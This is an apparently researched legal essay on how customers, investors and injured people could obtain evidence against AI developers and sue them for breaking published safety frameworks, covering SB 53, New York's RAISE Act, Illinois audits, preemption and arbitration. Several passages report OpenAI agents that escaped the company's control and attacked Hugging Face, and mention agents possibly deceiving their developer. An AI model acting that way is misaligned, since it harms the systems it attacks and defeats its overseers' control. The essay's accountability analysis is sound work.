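The easiest way is to compare the developer's framework with the model's transparency report, which must state how far outside evaluators were involved. If the framework promised an outside cyber test and the report mentions only internal tests, the plaintiff can cite that difference in its complaint. The developer could answer that the law requires only a summary, which need not list every test.

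A developer may have redacted parts of its published framework. California's act allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. California generally allows four years to bring a UCL claim and two years for a personal injury claim, so the full text should still exist if a plaintiff sues on time.

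SB 53 has no similar rule for internal test records that the developer never published. But a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so the supplier's lawyer would be wise to send a written warning as soon as possible.

Companies also publish reports on their own failures. OpenAI released a detailed technical report on the Hugging Face attack and commissioned an independent one, according to The Vanguard. Attorney General Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's publications in his suit. The Associated Press reports that he cites a research report in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it. But the company chooses which incidents to describe and in how much detail, and it may not mention its framework.

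### What the state keeps confidential

Asking the state for the developer's filings will not help a plaintiff much. SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from California's Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of models, and reports from protected whistleblowers. New York also exempts the first two, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

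What the public gets instead is an annual report in which the state combines information about incidents and removes the companies' names:

| | First annual report | Exempt from public-records requests |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2027 | Incident reports, internal-use assessments, whistleblower reports |
| New York | 2028 | Incident reports, internal-use assessments |
| Illinois | By 1 January 2029 | The same as California, plus unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers |

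California's attorney general must also produce an anonymised annual report on the whistleblower reports he has reviewed. A reader who learns, for example, that developers reported four losses of control cannot tell which company was responsible. Someone might guess correctly because there are so few large developers, but a guess is not enough for a lawsuit.

Some serious incidents may not appear. The attack on Hugging Face apparently did not kill or injure anyone, so it may not count as a critical safety incident unless the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the act describes.

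These exemptions apply to requests made to public agencies. The Public Records Act does not limit discovery in a lawsuit, so once the supplier has sued, it can ask the developer for its copy of an incident report. The developer may object that the report contains trade secrets. In response, judges often let the plaintiff's lawyers and experts see a document but forbid them to share it.

### Victims, investigators and insiders

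A victim sometimes knows about an attack before the developer does. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. A spokesman said in CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that OpenAI has since notified affected organisations. A company could learn from such a notice that it has been attacked and by whom, but it would still have to find out whether the developer broke a promise.

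Outside investigators can supply some of the missing information. The Midas Project based its accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's published documents, and the nonprofits suing five developers also draw on public sources. Such material is enough to file a complaint, but it rarely shows that a developer cancelled a particular test.

Public officials can investigate further. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the major AI developers, and attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, have asked OpenAI for information about the attack, according to CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. What officials learn usually stays confidential unless they sue or publish their findings.

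An employee who saw the order cancelling the test would be the best source, but SB 53 does not protect whistleblowers for giving information to the supplier's lawyer or to a journalist. An employee who emailed the order to the lawyer could be fired and accused of breaching a confidentiality agreement, though other laws might give some protection.

Investors' lawyers often interview former employees and cite them anonymously in the complaint. In *Zucco Partners v. Digimarc* (2009), the Ninth Circuit said that a complaint must describe such witnesses in enough detail to show that they were in a position to know what they claim. Plaintiffs can also learn from a whistleblower's retaliation lawsuit, because the complaint is normally public.

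SB 53 also creates useful evidence inside the company. When an employee reports through the anonymous internal channel, a large developer must update them monthly on its investigation and what it has done in response. If an engineer reported the missing test in March, the April and May updates would show what the company knew and when. A plaintiff who reaches discovery should ask for these updates early.

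The developer might claim that its investigation is privileged because lawyers ran it, but courts do not always accept this. In 2020 a federal judge in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, even though a law firm had commissioned it. The judge reasoned that the bank would have obtained a similar report for business reasons anyway. A plaintiff could make the same argument against a developer whose framework promises to investigate every incident.

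### What each kind of suit opens

The type of claim makes a large difference to how soon a plaintiff sees internal documents:

| Route | When the plaintiff can demand documents | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence or UCL suit in California state court | From 10 days after serving the company | Relevant internal documents, including emails, and testimony |
| The same claims in federal court | Usually after the two sides meet to plan discovery | Much the same |
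| Federal securities suit | Usually after the judge refuses to dismiss it | Much the same |
| Inspection of records under Delaware law | Before suing | Mainly board minutes and papers |

In state court, the supplier could ask for the contract with the outside testers, their invoices and any messages about the launch date. The company normally has 30 days to respond. Its request to dismiss the case does not automatically stop discovery, although judges often postpone discovery in complex cases.

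A developer can resist handing over trade secrets. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), a California appeals court required a plaintiff to show that a tyre maker's secret formulas were reasonably necessary to prove the case. Under this standard, a plaintiff would probably fail to get a model's weights but should have much less trouble getting an email that cancelled a test, because such an email is unlikely to be a trade secret.

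Investors have to wait longer for discovery. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 automatically pauses it while a motion to dismiss is pending, which can take a year or more. Congress passed the law partly because it believed that lawyers were filing weak cases and using the cost of discovery to force settlements. During the pause, a judge can allow discovery of specific documents if this is necessary to preserve evidence or prevent undue prejudice to one side.

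A government investigation may help investors get such an exception. In 2002, a federal judge in New York let investors in the WorldCom accounting fraud case see documents the company had already given to investigators. Copying them again cost little, and the investors risked falling behind others who were also pursuing the company's money. Other judges have refused similar requests, so an investor could not count on seeing what OpenAI or another developer gave an attorney general.

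### Inspecting a company's records in Delaware

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders, even those who own a single share, inspect internal records before suing, an option that customers and victims lack. A shareholder needs a proper purpose. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if there is a credible basis to suspect it, even without proof that it occurred. A mismatch between a framework and a transparency report might provide that basis.

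Before the 2025 amendment, shareholders could sometimes obtain extensive company records. The plaintiffs who sued Boeing's directors received hundreds of thousands of pages this way. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to inspect emails because the company had conducted important business by email.

Since March 2025, the law has limited most inspections to a list of formal records, such as board minutes, annual financial statements and the papers given to directors for their decisions. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable precision. To get other records, such as emails, they generally need to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those records are essential. If the company has not kept minutes, a court can order a substitute.

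The change hurts shareholders most when the wrongdoing happened below the board, because an engineer's message about the skipped test is now very hard to obtain. Shareholders can still get board minutes, and two years of minutes with no discussion of safety are evidence for an oversight claim.

The list may have a gap, though. If the directors received a safety report and did nothing, the company could argue that they did not receive it in connection with any decision. A court might reject this argument because accepting it would hide the evidence of inaction that many oversight claims depend on, but the wording gives the company some support.

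The company can require a shareholder to keep the records confidential, so she could not pass them to the medical supplier. But if she sues, the supplier can read the public version of her complaint.

### What the attorney general's suit could make public

Bonta's suit could bring out evidence that a private plaintiff can use. Anyone can read the complaint, and documents that the two sides file as evidence are generally public unless a judge finds a strong enough reason to seal them. Documents that OpenAI gives the state but neither side files will probably stay private, though a plaintiff with its own suit could ask OpenAI for copies.

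The complaint is not proof, and some federal judges disregard allegations that a private plaintiff copied from a government complaint and did not investigate. The plaintiff's lawyers would do better to use it to decide which documents to request and which former employees to interview.

Even the California attorney general says he has struggled to get information from OpenAI. About six weeks after serving its investigative subpoena, his office alleged that OpenAI had answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the office also alleged OpenAI withheld details of the full set of incidents it knew about.

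OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. No court has decided who is right, and six weeks is a short time for a large company to collect and review its records. Still, if the allegation is even partly true, a private plaintiff should expect a long fight over documents.

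### When a public judgment binds the company

A victory for the state could help private plaintiffs even more. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), shareholders accused a company of issuing a misleading statement about a merger. The SEC had sued separately over the same statement and won. The US Supreme Court held that the company could not reargue the statement's accuracy in the shareholders' suit. Lawyers call this rule issue preclusion, and California has a similar one.

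If a court found that OpenAI had misled the public about its monitoring, a customer might not have to prove that in her own lawsuit. She would still have to prove that she relied on the statement and lost money. The issue must also be the same in both cases, so a finding that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance would not establish that it broke its framework. If OpenAI won, private plaintiffs could usually still raise the same issue, because they had not taken part in the first case.

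The rule applies only to issues that a court actually decided. A settlement in which OpenAI paid a penalty without admitting anything would not bind it on any issue in later suits, and public enforcement cases often end that way.

Waiting for a judgment is risky too, because in California a judgment does not have this effect until appeals are over. If the state won at trial in 2029 and the appeal ended in 2031, the judgment would come too late for a UCL claim over statements made in July 2026, which would normally expire in July 2030. A plaintiff who wants to use the judgment should file on time and ask the court to pause the case.

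### The Illinois audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's framework rules, including the duty to follow their own frameworks. Neither California nor New York provides this source of information. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents.

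The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and an appropriately redacted copy, so private parties will be able to read at least part of every audit without suing. If the auditor wrote that the developer had released a model without the promised outside test, the supplier would have almost exactly the fact it needed. It could also use that fact in a California suit, since developers will probably have one framework for all three states.

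The unredacted audit report will be harder to get. Illinois exempts such reports and the auditors' working papers from its public-records law. The state may not have an unredacted copy, because the act entitles the attorney general and the emergency management agency only to a redacted one. But the developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, and the exemption does not prevent a plaintiff from requesting that copy in discovery.

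The auditor's files may contain less evidence than a plaintiff hopes. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that a developer can make the auditor review documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The firm also expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack experience with formal audits. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the audit's result.

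An audit could also help the developer. If a competent auditor had looked at the cyber tests and found no material departure from the framework, the supplier would have a harder time persuading a jury that the developer had been careless. A small breach might not appear in the report, because the auditor only has to describe material ones.

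## What could close these routes, and would more suits improve the frameworks?

Congress could replace state requirements to publish and follow a framework, including Illinois's audit requirement. But no federal proposal so far would clearly stop an injured person from suing for negligence or a misled customer from suing for deception. Arbitration clauses are a more immediate obstacle for customers. More lawsuits might not improve the frameworks, because developers could respond by making fewer promises.

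### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt state law, displacing it with federal law. The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to publish a framework, follow it and have an independent audit every year. Section 9 would bar states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

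The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is meant to reach. A sponsor's summary doesn't bind a court, but it would make it hard for California to win an argument that SB 53's obligations are not "new", since they were in force before the bill.

The bill lets states keep enforcing "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. Negligence law, the UCL and the False Advertising Law all fit that description.

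The clause does not mention tort or common law, and developers might exploit this. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued the maker of a balloon catheter that had burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices barred his negligence claim, even though negligence law applies to everyone. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word "requirement". But it has a clause sparing general laws, which the medical device statute lacked, so plaintiffs would have the better argument.

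If the July bill became law, the effects would probably be these:

| Claim | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Negligence, with the framework as evidence | Survives |
| Negligence per se or UCL claim based on a breach of SB 53 | Lost, but the plaintiff could try to rely on a breach of the federal act |
| False advertising | Survives |
| Securities fraud | Unaffected |
| Oversight claim against directors | Survives, with a federal duty in place of the state one |

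The second row depends on *Rose v. Bank of America*, in which customers based a state-law claim on a federal statute that gave them no right to sue. A Californian could similarly argue that a developer acted unlawfully by breaking the framework that the FRONTIER Act required it to follow. The developer would answer that Congress left enforcement to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who opt in. The clause on general laws would help the plaintiff, because the court in *Rose* relied on Congress's decision to leave consistent state laws in place.

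Congress is unlikely to pass the July version unchanged. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to preempt only less stringent state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Trahan published a summary of her version on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January must be reintroduced.

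Under this "floor preemption", someone would have to decide whether SB 53 is stricter than the federal act. The July bill allows penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, which is harsher than SB 53. But SB 53 protects whistleblowers, and the July bill has no section on them. If courts compared the two laws provision by provision, California might keep its whistleblower rules and lose its penalties.

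An earlier draft by the same two representatives, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted for three years state laws on how developers build models. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, it left general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place. That list does not include negligence, which comes mostly from court decisions, so under the draft injured people would have been less certain than customers that they could still sue.

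President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that federal law already preempts some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled.

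An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. If it succeeded, plaintiffs could no longer base their claims on a violation of SB 53, but they could still sue over carelessness or deception.

### Safe harbours and California's SB 813

California came close to giving developers much stronger protection. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert AI auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers do not have to hire one.

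The first versions of California's SB 813 offered developers significant legal protection if a private body certified their AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 bill as giving "civil immunity" for harm caused by a certified model. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early version created a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. Lawmakers later removed this presumption.

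The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit performed under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. The worker hurt at the water treatment plant would have had to overcome the certificate to win under the presumption, but under the final law the jury weighs the audit with the other evidence, including a promise that the developer broke.

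An audit could also hurt the developer. If the auditor warned in March that the filter did not work and the developer released the model in April anyway, the worker would want to show the jury the report. However, SB 813 does not itself make a developer liable just for failing to meet one of the recognised standards.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and would limit that organisation's liability. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Developers would not get this protection. But an evaluator that carelessly approved a dangerous model would not be liable to the people harmed, which removes one incentive to be thorough.

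### Arbitration clauses

Many customers have already agreed not to sue in court. An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a class waiver makes each customer bring a separate case. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have contained both, with 30 days to opt out.

In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple complained about paying roughly $30 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode California's rule against class waivers in consumer contracts like theirs. Under a similar waiver, a subscriber with a $12 claim over a false safety promise would have to arbitrate alone, which almost nobody does for that amount.

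Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of individual cases at once. If a company must pay $500 in fees for each one, 5,000 cases would cost it $2.5 million before any arbitrator considered whether the customers were right. Companies have rewritten their terms to make this harder, for instance by requiring arbitrators to handle similar claims in batches.

California offers customers another way around these clauses. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), a credit card holder challenged the marketing of a plan that was supposed to cover her payments if she lost her job. The California Supreme Court held that a company must leave customers at least one forum, whether court or arbitration, in which to seek a public injunction, an order whose main purpose is to protect the general public from future violations. The rule applies to all three consumer laws that a misled subscriber would use.

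An order to stop advertising untested models as tested would probably qualify under the *McGill* rule. There is a good argument that an order to run a promised biological weapons test would too, because the test would protect everybody. But the rule does not revive claims for money, and the customer must still have suffered a loss herself.

Federal judges have accepted the *McGill* rule and then narrowed it. In *Blair v. Rent-A-Center* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that the Federal Arbitration Act does not override the rule. Two years later, in *Hodges v. Comcast*, the same court held that an order mainly benefiting a cable company's own subscribers was not a public injunction. A company can also comply with *McGill* by letting the arbitrator issue public injunctions, which may keep the dispute out of public court.

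The worker at the water plant never signed a contract with the developer, so an arbitration clause would not bind her. Investors have usually been free of such clauses too, but this may change. In September 2025, the SEC announced that it would no longer delay a company's share offering because of a mandatory arbitration clause. But a 2025 amendment to Delaware's corporation law appears to prohibit such clauses for companies incorporated there, including Anthropic.

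### First Amendment objections

A developer might argue that a state cannot force it to publish a framework and then hold it liable for the contents. The best support for this argument is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to take positions on contested political questions.

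The developer would say that catastrophic AI risk is contested too. California would reply that a framework mostly covers testing, security and internal procedures. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services if the burden is reasonable. A duty to describe a test therefore seems fairly safe, but a duty to publish a judgment about how likely a model is to cause mass deaths is easier to challenge.

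Striking down the duty to publish would not give developers a right to publish falsehoods. Companies have to file annual reports with the SEC, and investors can sue when the reports are false. Whether a framework counts as commercial speech under *Kasky* would matter for false advertising claims. It would matter much less in a negligence case, where the plaintiff sues over the developer's conduct and uses the framework as evidence. The US Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment does not prevent courts from using speech as evidence of motive or intent.

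### Are public penalties enough?

The best argument for private suits is that SB 53's penalties are very small compared with a large developer's revenue. Anthropic averaged about $1 million of revenue every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026. If a developer of that size skipped a test to release a model two weeks early, and the model accounted for only 1% of its revenue, the early release would bring in about $17 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million.

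An attorney general also has many other laws to enforce and must choose a few cases. California's suit against OpenAI followed an attack that was in the news for months. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex involved no visible harm to anyone and does not appear to have led to any penalty.

Private suits would fill this gap unevenly. A misled subscriber may be owed $12 and shareholders may claim billions, but neither amount depends much on how dangerous the broken promise was. A developer that skips a biological weapons test owes nothing under any of these laws if nobody finds out.

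Lawmakers could instead raise the public penalty. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a breach that lasted 90 days could cost a developer up to $90 million. Higher penalties would deter developers more predictably than class actions, although officials would still have to discover the breach and decide to sue.

Critics of private suits also worry that judges and juries will set safety standards before anyone knows which safeguards work. Courts have done this in medicine. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a 32-year-old woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40, because the disease affected only about one in 25,000 of them. The Washington Supreme Court held that her doctors were negligent anyway, since the test was cheap and harmless. Critics objected that the judges had overlooked the burden of false alarms on healthy patients.

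The danger is greater for AI because the technology changes quickly. If a jury in 2027 penalised a developer for leaving out a particular filter, its competitors might keep that filter for years to avoid being sued, even after better protections became available. But a jury's verdict binds only the parties to the case, and later juries can hear evidence about newer methods. An injunction that requires a specific test is more likely to become outdated, though the developer can ask the judge to change it.

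### Have developers become vaguer?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers a comparison, since the company rewrote it in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor |
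| Future safeguards | Required standards, depending on what a model could do | Public goals, with Anthropic grading its own progress |
| Reporting | Summaries of its assessments when it deployed a model | Regular reports on the risks of its models |

The first two changes would make a suit harder. Under the old wording, a plaintiff had to show that Anthropic had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Under the new wording, she would also have to prove that Anthropic had a significant lead, which its rivals would dispute. And if Anthropic only missed a goal, it would not have broken a promise.

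The timing fits the theory that legal risk makes developers cautious, but other evidence points to competition as the reason. The title of Semafor's report on the change, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), gives a commercial motive, and the new condition is about competitors. No public evidence appears to link the revision to a fear of lawsuits.

Breaking Anthropic's voluntary policy does not by itself violate SB 53, so if the company had been worried mainly about the act, it would have had more reason to weaken its separate Frontier Compliance Framework. But customers and investors can sue over false statements in either document, so general legal risk could still have played some part.

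OpenAI introduced a similar exception in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, before SB 53 became law. It said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So developers were already making their promises more conditional when no state penalised them for breaking a framework.

One revision by one company is not enough evidence to answer the question. A better test would be to count the firm and conditional promises in every large developer's framework before and after 2026, and compare them with the same counts for the policies of developers too small to be covered by SB 53's framework requirement.

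### What happened when litigation risk changed elsewhere

Studies of financial disclosure provide better evidence about cause and effect. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), by Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, examines the "universal demand" laws that 23 states adopted between 1989 and 2005. These laws require shareholders to ask the board to sue before they file a derivative suit, even when asking would be futile. Because the states acted in different years, the researchers could compare companies that had just gained this protection with companies that had not.

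Companies disclosed more once derivative suits became harder to bring. They issued more earnings forecasts, filed more voluntary announcements with the SEC and wrote longer discussions of their business in their annual reports. The increase came mainly from companies that had faced a higher risk of such suits. This supports the critics, since it suggests the threat of litigation had discouraged disclosure.

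Houston and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019). They studied three legal events that raised or lowered companies' risk of being sued, and compared the affected companies with similar unaffected ones. Companies issued more earnings forecasts when the risk rose and fewer when it fell. The change was mostly in forecasts of bad news, probably because investors find it harder to claim that a company hid a problem if it warned them early.

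The two results are compatible if the type of suit matters. A company that fears suits over hidden problems has a reason to disclose them, while one that fears suits over its managers' decisions may prefer to reveal less about those decisions. Anthropic's prospectus, with its 93 pages of risk factors, looks like an example of the first, although every company that goes public has to list its risks.

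This suggests that suing AI developers over false or incomplete test reports would encourage fuller reporting, while suing them over ambitious promises would discourage them from making such promises. Anthropic's revision also fits this pattern, whatever the reason for it, because the company promised less and reported more.

The comparison has serious limits. Both studies measured only how much companies disclosed, not whether they kept their promises or became safer. Investors can check an earnings forecast within months, but nobody may ever learn whether a safeguard would have stopped an attack. Companies can also stop issuing forecasts, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to keep publishing frameworks. A developer worried about lawsuits will therefore tend to use vaguer language, which would not show up in a count of forecasts or pages.

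Rules on the minimum content of a framework would limit developers' ability to avoid lawsuits by making vague promises. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to issue such rules. If the rules required a developer to name its tests and say who performs them, the developer could no longer promise only "appropriate safeguards".
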